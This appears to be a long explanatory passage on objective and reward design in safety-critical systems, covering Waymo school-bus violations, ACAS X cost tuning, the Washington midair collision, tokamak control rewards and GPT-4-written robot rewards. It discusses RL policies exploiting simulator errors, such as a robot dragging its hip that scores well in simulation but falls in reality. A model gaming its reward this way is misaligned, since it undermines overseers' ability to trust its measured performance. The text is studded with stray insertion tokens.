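The 82% figure is almost no evidence about school buses, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anybody adds nothing to the crash figures. Even if one such pass in a hundred injured a child, an appalling rate, the 34 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta would have had a 71% chance of injuring nobody (0.99 to the power of 34). If a child had been hurt, one more crash among about 185 would hardly have changed the 82%.

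A fair test would compare how often Waymo cars and human drivers pass a stopped school bus when they meet one. Koopmanrougly compares violations per car instead. About 200 Waymo cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, and he puts the figure for human drivers at around 1 per 100. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because robotaxis drive much further than private cars. Waymo's fleet of 2,000 to 3,000 cars drives two million miles a week, or 650 to 1,000 miles per car, which is perhaps three to five times as far as a private car. Adjusted for distance, Waymo's figure falls to between 2.4 and 4, which is still worse than the human one. However, most of the violations happened before or soon after the repair, so they don't show whether the repaired cars do better than people. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus,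 which is the number needed to calculate a rate per encounter.

Austin's school police compared repeat offences instead. About 98% of the drivers who got a ticket in the first half of the school year did not get a second one, while Waymo kept getting tickets. "The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford, the assistant chief, told The Texas Tribune. A ticket can change how a person drives the next morning, while a Waymo car keeps driving the same way until engineers find the cause and install new software. Comparing repeat offences is still a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more school buses than one person does.

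## An aircraft collision-avoidance system computed from a cost function

Waymo could learn from school bus violations that injured nobody, but a single failure of an airliner's collision-avoidance system can kill hundreds of people. The system's designers therefore have to correct its objective before any aircraft carries the system.

The best-documented example is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it with other organisations for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The engineers wrote a cost function and a statistical model of how aircraft move and pilots respond. A computer used both to calculate the best advice to give pilots in every situation in the model.

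ACAS X is meant to succeed TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners carry worldwide. When TCAS predicts a collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Its advice comes from a large set of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over decades. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues noted in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) that the justification for some of these rules had been lost. Version 7.1, a minor revision of TCAS, took nearly six years.

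The rules also rely on pilots behaving as expected. In 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen, Germany, and TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb descended instead, following an air traffic controller's instructions, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the crew that was obeying it.

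A program that learned from each close call would keep changing in service. According to the 2010 report, this would make it a poor fit for equipment that regulators must standardize and certify. The engineers therefore computed the whole policy in advance and kept it fixed.

### States, advisories and costs

*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a research version of ACAS X as a Markov decision process. Each state combines five quantities: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they might come dangerously close, and the status of any advisory. A grid of values for these quantities gives about 15 million states.

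The actions range from no advisory, through "do not climb" and "do not descend", to an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which the system can later strengthen to 2,500. The transition probabilities account for random changes in vertical speed and variation in how quickly pilots respond.

| Event | Cost | Number of events that cost as much as one near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
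| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Reversal, such as from "climb" to "descend" | 0.008 | 125 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | 111 |
| Weakening | 0.001 | 1,000 |

A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This is a cautious proxy for a collision, since most aircraft that pass 90 feet apart land safely. It is also crude, because it penalizes a vertical separation of 99 feet as heavily as an impact but does not penalize a separation of 101 feet.

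With these costs, issuing an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points. The 2010 report used an alert cost of 0.1, which would require a reduction of ten percentage points, and called that value arbitrary. It suggested that designers who find relative costs hard to judge could choose the level of safety they want and then find the alert cost that produces it. Asmar and Kochenderfer arrived at their values through several rounds of tuning.

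### Working backwards from the collision

The computer finds the best action in each state by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards. Let *J*ₖ(*s*) be the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* steps left. Then

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) ],

where *C* is the immediate cost of action *a*, *T* is the probability that it leads to state *s′*, and the sum covers all possible next states.

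Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other, and divide the sky into layers 200 feet deep, with the other aircraft in the middle of layer 0. A climb at 1,500 feet per minute crosses one layer in eight seconds, so let each step last eight seconds. If the pilots get no alert, their aircraft has an 80% chance of staying in its layer and a 10% chance each of drifting up or down by one. If they get a "climb" alert, it has an 80% chance of rising one layer, a 10% chance of rising two and a 10% chance of not rising at all. A "descend" alert works the same way downwards. Each step with an alert costs 0.0025. (These probabilities are invented, and the example ignores the pilots' delay.)

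When the aircraft pass each other, the cost is 1 in layer 0 and 0 in every other layer. The expected costs one step earlier are as follows.

| Layer | No alert | Climb | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.0025 + 0.10 = 0.1025 | Climb |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | Climb |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0025 | No alert |

The smaller figure in each row becomes the cost of being in that layer with one step left, and the computer uses it to calculate the costs for the step before. For an aircraft in layer 2 with 16 seconds left, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.00025, because the aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of drifting into layer 1 and needing an alert then. Alerting now costs ten times as much, so waiting is better. In layer 0, waiting costs 0.0825 and climbing at once costs 0.0025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.1025 = 0.01475, so the system should alert immediately.

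If the cost function assigned 0.1 to an alert, as in the 2010 report, climbing and waiting would score the same in layer 1 with one step left. An alert would count as much as a one-in-ten chance of a near collision.

The 2012 version of the cost table took about ten minutes to calculate on a desktop computer and filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up the costs of the possible actions in the table. It uses a set of weighted estimates, so uncertainty about the other aircraft's position affects the choice of action.

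The calculation finds the best policy for the modelled problem, apart from small errors due to the grid. If the table gives bad advice, engineers can therefore usually look for the fault in the costs or the model, without having to rule out insufficient training of a learning algorithm.

### Nine versions in fifteen months

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team tuned the costs. Over fifteen months, the engineers computed nine versions of the table, tested each one and changed the costs to correct what they disliked. They estimated safety on millions of encounters generated by a model of American air traffic, which Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of radar records. To measure disruption, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy airport areas. They also examined hundreds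 of encounters by hand.

The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart.

An optimiser can produce this behaviour if the cost function penalises reversals only lightly. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, a small change in the estimated position can make descending look better than climbing, and the next estimate can change the answer back. The method in the 2010 report also assumed that all uncertainty about the current state would disappear by the next step, so it ignored the possibility that the next estimate would be wrong too. Holland and colleagues don't say that this assumption caused the ten reversals, but it would tend to produce too many reversals.

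They raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost. The final version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

The first three versions also told pilots to climb or descend more often than TCAS did, even though they alerted less often overall. Those instructions disrupt a flight more than an instruction to level off. The engineers raised the general cost of alerts and added a cost that depended on how far the advised vertical speed differed from the current one. The new term accounted for how much an alert would make pilots change what they were doing, which the original cost function had left out.

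The main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| Share of the original risk | TCAS | Final version of ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Near collisions that the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Total risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without a collision-avoidance system, about 15 would happen with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. ACAS X's own advice would cause about eight of those 15.

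Holland and colleagues say alerts fell by 50% in their main text, but by 59% in their abstract and summary table. This section uses 59%, which is probably right because the reductions they list for large airlines, regional airlines and business jets range from 52% to 64%. There were 28% fewer instructions to climb or descend. ACAS X strengthened its advice 6% more often, because it tends to start with the gentlest advice that might work.

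The FAA's monitoring programme collected the recorded encounters because TCAS had issued an alert, so replaying them favours ACAS X by leaving out any in which only ACAS X would alert. Modelled traffic doesn't have this bias. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations of two aircraft with the same system, ACAS X alerted in 28% of encounters and TCAS in 53%, so a large part of the reduction in alerts appears to be real.

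The engineers worked by trial and error, which Knox and colleagues criticized in driving research, but with better safeguards. They judged each version by measures separate from its cost function and required it to match or beat an existing system. They could also make all their mistakes in simulation. They could still have fitted the costs too closely to their own test encounters, so checks by other methods would be useful.

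### The price of fewer reversals

The Überlingen collision shows why a system sometimes needs to reverse its advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer measured this trade-off for a related rule, under which, if two aircraft have chosen conflicting manoeuvres and are within 200 feet of each other vertically, the one with priority may not reverse its advice for ten seconds.

When both crews followed their advisories, the rule reduced the risk ratio from 0.59% to 0.33%. When the crew without priority ignored its advisories, the rule raised the risk ratio from 2.49% to 2.89%, which was still lower than the 5.14% for TCAS. On these figures alone, the rule improves safety if fewer than about 40% of crews without priority ignore their advisories.

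Pilots often don't meet that condition. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported in early 2026 that, by the FAA's figures, only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. If a third of crews ignored their advisories and got no protection, the overall risk ratio would be about 34% with ACAS X and 36% with TCAS, so persuading more pilots to comply would matter far more than the difference between the two tables.

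This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the advisories that pilots ignore may mostly be ones where they can see that the other aircraft is harmless. Even so, the alert cost may also help prevent collisions, since studies cited by The Air Current suggest that pilots respond more readily when a system gives fewer nuisance alerts. The five state variables describe only the current encounter, so the calculation can't account for trust that pilots have lost through earlier false alarms. Designers have to allow for that effect themselves when they choose the alert cost.

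### What the model leaves out

A table computed from sensible costs can still give strange advice if the model is wrong. A simplified version described in 2012 gave no alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision. In its model, pilots always took exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would add the cost of alerting without changing the outcome. Uber's software likewise did not brake hard when it could no longer prevent the impact.

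Raising the cost of a collision would not have helped here either. The alerts returned when the engineers allowed some chance of an immediate response. The full ACAS X model includes a wide range of response delays.

The same simplified version also delayed some alerts when two level aircraft were at almost the same altitude. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, but waiting a few seconds could show which aircraft was drifting above the other, and so avoid advice that the system would later have to reverse.

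However, waiting longer to alert makes the system depend more on pilots responding promptly. In one typical head-on encounter, Asmar and Kochenderfer's version alerted about five seconds later than TCAS. When they delayed one crew's response by two seconds, the risk ratio rose by about 130% for ACAS X and 35% for TCAS. ACAS X was still safer, but its advantage over TCAS was smaller than with standard pilots.

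The model also left out approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, in which two aircraft fly close together on purpose. The table therefore treated these aircraft like any others on converging paths, and the 2012 version issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS in these encounters, an increase that Kochenderfer and colleagues put at 38%. The team later optimised a separate table for these approaches instead of raising the penalty for alerts everywhere.

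The main table also assumes that the other aircraft has no collision-avoidance system. If both aircraft have one, both crews may get an advisory to climb. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations, the risk ratio was 4.92% without coordination and 0.33% with a full set of coordination rules. The engineers implemented these rules as extra costs that the aircraft's computer adds in flight. For example, an advisory gets an infinite cost if it conflicts with one that the system on the aircraft with priority has already selected.

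With two other aircraft nearby, designers must decide how to combine the costs. Asmar and Kochenderfer give this example.

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for the first aircraft | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for the second aircraft | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs favours climbing, while minimizing the larger cost favours descending. Adding also counts the cost of the same alert twice, which can delay the alert when the pilots need more time. Using only the larger cost avoids this but ignores the risk from the less threatening aircraft. Neither method is optimal. An optimal solution would require a table with at least three more variables for every extra aircraft.

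### Checking the table by other methods

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used mathematical proof to check the system's advice in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). A hybrid system is a model that combines continuous movement, such as a climb, with separate decisions, such as a new advisory. They identified the positions in which an advisory is safe if the other aircraft keeps to a straight path and the pilot responds at least as strongly as assumed.

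In a simple case, both aircraft are level at the same altitude. The pilot takes five seconds to respond to a "climb" advisory, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. Gaining 100 feet takes about 10.6 seconds from the advisory, so an advisory issued with less time than that before the aircraft meet can't prevent a near collision unless the pilot does better than assumed. Jeannin and colleagues derived conditions of this kind for the whole range of speeds and positions, and verified them with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

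They then compared these conditions with the advice in the ACAS X table and found states where their theorem did not classify the advice as safe. Such a counterexample doesn't always need correcting, because the system may still be able to strengthen or reverse its advice in time. The cost function also allows a small risk where removing it would require too many alerts, while the proof allows none. But each counterexample gives engineers a specific case to examine, even one that random tests would rarely produce.

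Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an event is when the system follows its table. It uses much the same backward arithmetic as dynamic programming, but with the actions already fixed. In the example with layers, an aircraft that starts climbing from layer 0 with 16 seconds left has a 1% chance of a near collision, which happens only if it fails to rise in both steps. Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou built their own model-checking software for *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) because existing tools couldn't handle ACAS X well enough.

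The method covers every path in the model, including very rare ones, and engineers can repeat the calculation with pilots who respond more slowly than those in the original model. The method can't show what happens in a situation the model omits, such as a parallel approach.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely ways a prototype could fail. The search program controls the random parts of the simulation, such as how the aircraft manoeuvre, and earns a reward when they cause a near collision. This check was less independent, because Kochenderfer had also helped design ACAS X.

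At each step, the search program also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a more likely sequence has a higher total. For example, three disturbances with a one-in-ten chance each have a combined probability of one in 1,000 and score −6.9. A single disturbance with a one-in-10,000 chance scores −9.2. If both lead to a near collision, the search ranks the first higher.

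This search found more near collisions than ordinary random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. It needs no access to the table or the state inside the simulator, so engineers can apply it to the complete system. But a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that none exist, because it may have missed some.

Researchers later used the method on simulated cars approaching a pedestrian crossing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Anthony Corso and colleagues found that, with its original reward function, the method tended to return collisions that no car could have avoided and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They changed the reward function to favour more useful and varied failures.

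Shuo Feng and colleagues developed a related method in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), but used it to estimate how often a car crashes. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that mattered most, and left uneventful driving out of the training data. To avoid exaggerating the crash rate, they weighted each crash by the manoeuvre's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. If a driver cuts in once in 100,000 opportunities on real roads but once in ten in the test, a resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

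Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speedup applied to estimating death rates, RAND's 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000. The estimate would still depend on how well the simulated drivers matched real ones.

### The Washington collision and the 900-foot limit

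On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter about 300 feet above the ground, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet had TCAS, which warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but did not tell them to climb or descend. Wagner (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the NTSB, that TCAS worked as designed. It withholds instructions to climb or descend, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing.

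ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, has the same limits. Asmar and Kochenderfer's cost function imposes them by assigning an infinite cost to every advisory at low altitude. At higher altitudes, reducing the risk of a near collision by 0.25 percentage points can be enough to justify an alert, but the function rules out alerts below the limit even when a collision is certain. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* quotes Neal Suchy, the FAA's TCAS programme manager, as saying that neither system would have issued a resolution advisory in Washington.

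Engineers set the limits decades ago to prevent nuisance alerts, when transponders couldn't distinguish a flying aircraft from one waiting on the ground. Modern transponders can, but ACAS X kept the limits, partly so that pilots could move between the old and new systems without learning different rules. Tuning the system above 900 feet would not have revealed how much protection was lost below that height by keeping them.

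In NTSB simulations, lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. This is strong evidence for reconsidering the limit, but it measures only the benefit of lowering it. An aircraft about to land may be unable to climb quickly enough and has little room to descend. Unnecessary advisories would also interrupt pilots during one of the busiest parts of a flight.

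Other simulations of the accident showed smaller gains from existing designs. ACAS Xa would have warned the jet's crew of traffic eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. A prototype for helicopters, ACAS Xr, would have warned the Army crew 73 seconds before the collision and would have reduced the risk of a near collision by more than half without any change to the airliner's limits.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS under current rules, and that airlines retrofit existing ones. It also asked the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits and require them if they prove safe. For helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, it recommended that the FAA require ACAS Xr once the system's standard is ready.

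The FAA approved the standard for ACAS Xa in 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in 2022. But The Air Current reported in early 2026 that the agency had not yet certified any commercial ACAS X unit. The outlet also reported that ACAS X on airliners reduces nuisance alerts by 65% and collision risk by 20%. The reduction in collision risk was much larger in the 2013 tests, at 59%. The Air Current didn't explain the difference, which may reflect later changes to the system or different test conditions, so the 2013 result is best treated as applying only to the version tested.

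In replies published in May 2026, the FAA told the NTSB that it would update the standards for collision-avoidance systems and might revise the altitude limits. The Air Current reported that the FAA did not commit to requiring ACAS X. In September, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies on the Washington collision unacceptable, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*.

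According to the House Transportation Committee (2026), a bill in the House would give the FAA 180 days to evaluate the limits. The NTSB objected that the bill would leave later steps to a committee and so did not fully carry out the NTSB's recommendations. On 17 November, House and Senate leaders announced a deal on a broader safety law. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the law would require many aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions. ACAS X needs this equipment, but Walsh mentions no requirement to install ACAS X itself.

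## A fusion plasma and a walking robot trained in simulation

The designers of ACAS X could make their mistakes in simulation because the paths of two converging aircraft are fairly easy to model. A fusion plasma or a robot's foot on grass is harder to model, and a program trained in simulation also learns from the simulator's errors. Two research teams have nevertheless trained controllers entirely in simulation and then run them on hardware without further training. Both also published cases in which the simulated score did not match the real result.

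### Turning a plasma's shape into a score

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for fusion. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine in Lausanne, has 19 magnetic coils, and its controller sets their voltages 10,000 times a second. Engineers normally combine several controllers to do this and have to redo much of the design when physicists want a different plasma shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with a single neural network.

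Physicists give the network targets, such as the current through the plasma and 32 points on its boundary. During training, the reward function measures the error for each target, converts it to a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores. One second of perfect control earns 100 points. If the simulation crosses a limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, the run ends with a large negative reward.

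Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give formulas for a later version. Designers choose a "good" error, which scores 1, and a "bad" error, which scores 0.1. Between and beyond them,

score = 2 / (1 + 19ᵘ), where *u* = (error − good) / (bad − good),

with a maximum of 1. For the plasma's boundary, the original settings were 0.5 cm and 5 cm, so an error of 2 cm scores 0.55. The function then combines the scores *x*ᵢ, with weights *w*ᵢ, into

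*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢe^(*αx*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢe^(*αx*ᵢ).

When *α* is 0, the total is a weighted average, so an accurate current can make up for a bad shape. When *α* is strongly negative, the total is close to the worst score. Two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.5 if *α* is 0 and 0.11 if *α* is −5.

The negative setting prevents one success from hiding a failure, but Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative *α* removes the incentive to improve the better-scoring components. It can even reverse that incentive. With *α* at −5 and the worse score stuck at 0.1, raising the better score from 0.9 to 1 lowers the total from 0.114 to 0.110, and the total is highest when the better score is only about 0.36. Scoring 1 on everything is still best, but a program that has not yet learned to fix its worst error can gain by doing other things less well.

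The discount factor also limits how far into the future the objective extends. Degrave and colleagues set it at 0.99 per step, and each step lasts a tenth of a millisecond. A penalty 46 milliseconds away counts about 1% as much as an immediate one, so training barely discourages an action whose only bad effect comes half a second later.

### Steering away from the simulator's errors

The simulator calculates how the plasma responds to the coils, but some properties, such as the plasma's electrical resistance and pressure, vary between experiments in ways nobody can predict exactly. Degrave and colleagues picked new values for each simulated run, within ranges based on real experiments, and did not give them to the program, so it had to find a policy that worked across the whole range. Engineers call this technique domain randomization.

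Randomization doesn't help when the simulator leaves something out. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. The team added a reward term that penalized coil currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current. Other reward terms and stopping rules kept the controller away from plasma states that the simulator was known to model badly.

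A coil current near zero isn't a problem in itself, so penalizing it resembles awarding the points for driving technique that Knox and colleagues criticized. But this penalty keeps the program in conditions that the simulator models accurately. The twitching creatures in Krakovna's list instead exploited errors in the simulated physics. Designers can add a penalty like this only for simulator errors they already know about.

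On TCV, the network kept the plasma current within an average of 0.62 kiloamperes of its target and the boundary within 0.75 cm. The team had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm reasonable aims. The network also controlled tall, narrow plasmas, which hold heat better but are less stable, and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, the full length of that test. To control two plasmas, the team mainly had to change the starting state and the reward, whereas a conventional design would have needed new controllers.

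In one run, the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, which left the program free to choose the shape. It made the plasma rounder, which removed a vertical instability. The missing condition in the Lego reward had left the same kind of freedom, but this time the result was welcome. The rounder shape would have been a failure if the physicists had wanted to study a tall plasma.

### A stricter reward

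Under the original settings, any boundary error below 0.5 cm scored 1, so reducing the error further did not raise the score. The program's average error in simulation on a simple plasma was 0.57 cm. When Tracey and colleagues set the good error to zero and the bad error to 2.5 cm, the average fell to 0.20 cm.

The same change failed on a harder task. A "snowflake" plasma has two X-points (points where the magnetic surfaces cross) close together. When the program trained from scratch with a strict reward for their position, it rarely got close enough to earn a useful score, and its average X-point error was 1.20 cm, compared with 0.67 cm under the lenient reward. Training with the lenient reward first and then the strict one reduced the error to 0.29 cm.

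This gives some support to Knox and colleagues' untested suggestion that designers could start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the car improves. But on the simple plasma, gradually tightening the reward during training gave an error of 0.49 cm, no clear improvement on the original settings.

The team then tried the stricter rewards on the real machine.

| Average error | Simulation | TCV |
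|---|---|---|
| Boundary of a simple plasma, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Boundary of a simple plasma, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| X-points of a snowflake plasma, earlier controller | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| X-points of a snowflake plasma, stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

For the simple plasma, the stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it in the real plasma. The table compares single experiments, so chance may explain part of the difference. Tracey and colleagues suspect the cause was the plasma's resistance, which was near the edge of the range used in training.

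The snowflake controller cut the error on the real machine by about half (Tracey and colleagues report 59.7%, but their own figures give 52%). But the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and the controller lost it 0.58 seconds after taking over. The error in the table covers only the time before that. A designer who looked only at simulated accuracy would have chosen the stricter reward both times, and would not have known that one controller would do worse on the real machine and the other would lose the plasma.

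### A simulator built from old experiments

Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to prevent tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and the plasma can escape, at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Their paper, *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, reports that the controller kept the plasma on a stable path while maintaining high performance. They describe the task as avoiding an obstacle, because the controller has to raise the plasma's pressure without entering the region where tearing occurs.

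The team first trained a neural network on past DIII-D experiments to predict how likely tearing was, then used those predictions to train the controller, according to Freethink's *AI solves huge problem holding back fusion power*. GlobalSpec's *Taming tokamak plasma with AI* reports that the system forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead in tests on DIII-D. That leaves time to change the plasma before the instability forms, whereas existing methods suppress it afterwards.

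A predictor trained on real data avoids some of the errors in simplified equations, but it is reliable only near conditions that earlier experiments covered. Rewarding higher pressure can push an optimiser outside those conditions. If the predictor underestimates the risk there, the result will look like an improvement until someone tries it on the machine.

Ricardo Shousha, who worked on the experiments, imagines using one large reward function to control several instabilities at once, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*. Designers would have to decide how much extra risk of one instability to accept in order to reduce the risk of another.

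### A language model as reward designer

In all these projects, people still wrote and adjusted the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave that job to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can sense and do. It writes 16 reward functions, and a reinforcement learning program trains a policy with each. A separate task score, written by people, then ranks the policies.

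The best reward function goes back to GPT-4 with a summary of how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 can use these figures to find a term that is too weak or has no effect, and then writes 16 new versions. The search lasts five rounds, and the team ran it five times per task, so each task required up to 400 training runs.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka had an advantage because its search selected rewards using the same task score later used to evaluate them, but the experts also had one because the learning program's settings had been tuned for their rewards.

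The task score is also an objective, and it can be wrong. Ma and colleagues had people watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what GPT-4 should change in the reward. The revised reward produced a slower, steadier runner. Most of 20 viewers preferred it to the runner trained with the reward Eureka had selected by task score.

Eureka automates the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues found in driving research. It tries far more reward functions than a person could, but it still fits them to one learning program and one simulator. It also removes the person who might have noticed that a high-scoring policy looked odd. If a gait works only because of an error in the simulated physics, the search will keep the reward function that produced it.

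### A fast runner that fell over

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) observed this in *DrEureka* with a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The target speed was 2 metres per second. Eureka's reward combined a speed term with penalties for jerky actions and rotation, and the simulated robot reached 1.83 metres per second by dragging three feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

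DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the task description. For the running task, the instruction states that the policy will control a real robot and specifies a steady body at a height of 0.34 metres and smooth leg movements within the joints' limits. GPT-4 then wrote a reward that multiplied five scores, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, so the other scores could not make up for a very low score on one.

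| Reward | Speed in simulation | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

A search that ranked these two rewards by simulated speed would have chosen the one that failed. Choosing the better one required information from outside the simulator, which people supplied in the instruction. They also gave guidance in other tasks. For a robot hand turning a cube, they asked for a slow rotation because the simulator produced extreme speed readings. For another task, they told GPT-4 roughly how small to make any penalty on motor force.

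DrEureka next sets up domain randomization. It tests the first policy in simulations with one physical property changed at a time and records the range in which the policy still works. GPT-4 uses those ranges to propose narrower ones for the final training. Ma and colleagues trained policies on 16 proposals and tried them all on the real robot. The policies averaged 1.66 metres per second and the best reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a policy trained with a reward and randomization designed by people. When GPT-4 did not receive the measured ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved in jerky, dangerous ways, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cutoff.

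Each of the 16 policies had trained under different simulated conditions, so the team had no good way to pick the best one in simulation and tried them all on the robot. This trial and error on hardware is acceptable for a small robot that costs less than $10,000, but nobody could choose a controller for a power plant by running 16 candidates and seeing which ones tripped the safety system.

In one test, a robot walked on a yoga ball. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, but the real one was hollow and bouncy. The researchers described this difference to GPT-4, which set wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounce. In the laboratory, the real robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds, while a person held a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe area. Outdoors, at limited speed, it walked for more than four minutes. So a simulator with an important error can still be useful,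 at least if the designers know about the error and can vary the right properties to compensate for it.

### Sentences as driving rewards

Language models can also score a car's behaviour while it trains. *VLM-RL* (2024) rewards a simulated car according to whether the scene fits a positive or a negative description. *DriveMind* (2025) generates new descriptions when a scene looks unfamiliar. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to streets with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles.

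Their reward uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers. The lists are similar when the sentence fits the picture. For an overhead picture of the street, the first part of the reward is

The reward is half the similarity to "The road is clear with no car accidents" minus half the similarity to "Two cars have collided with each other on the road".

If a detector finds a person, a cyclist, a motorcycle or one of several animals in the front camera's view, a larger vision-language model describes the danger based on recent frames. CLIP then compares the camera image with that description, and the result goes into the reward.

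The combined figure sets a target speed. In Huang and colleagues' example settings, −0.1 or less means stop and 0.2 or more means the maximum speed, so 0.05 means half the maximum. The car scores well for matching the target speed, staying in the centre of its lane, pointing along the road and not swerving. Huang and colleagues multiply these scores because a weighted sum would let a car make up for dangerous driving on one measure with points from another. A collision brings a large penalty.

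They compared their reward with others in the CARLA simulator. The table shows selected results at the end of training.

| Reward | Runs with a collision | Collisions per km | Distance per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 8% | 131 | 14 m |
| Hand-written weighted sum | 29% | 2.71 | 561 m |
| Code written by a language model | 93% | 0.81 | 1,284 m |
| Two fixed sentences (*VLM-RL*) | 41% | 1.50 | 807 m |
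| *DriveVLM-RL* | 19% | 1.61 | 1,347 m |

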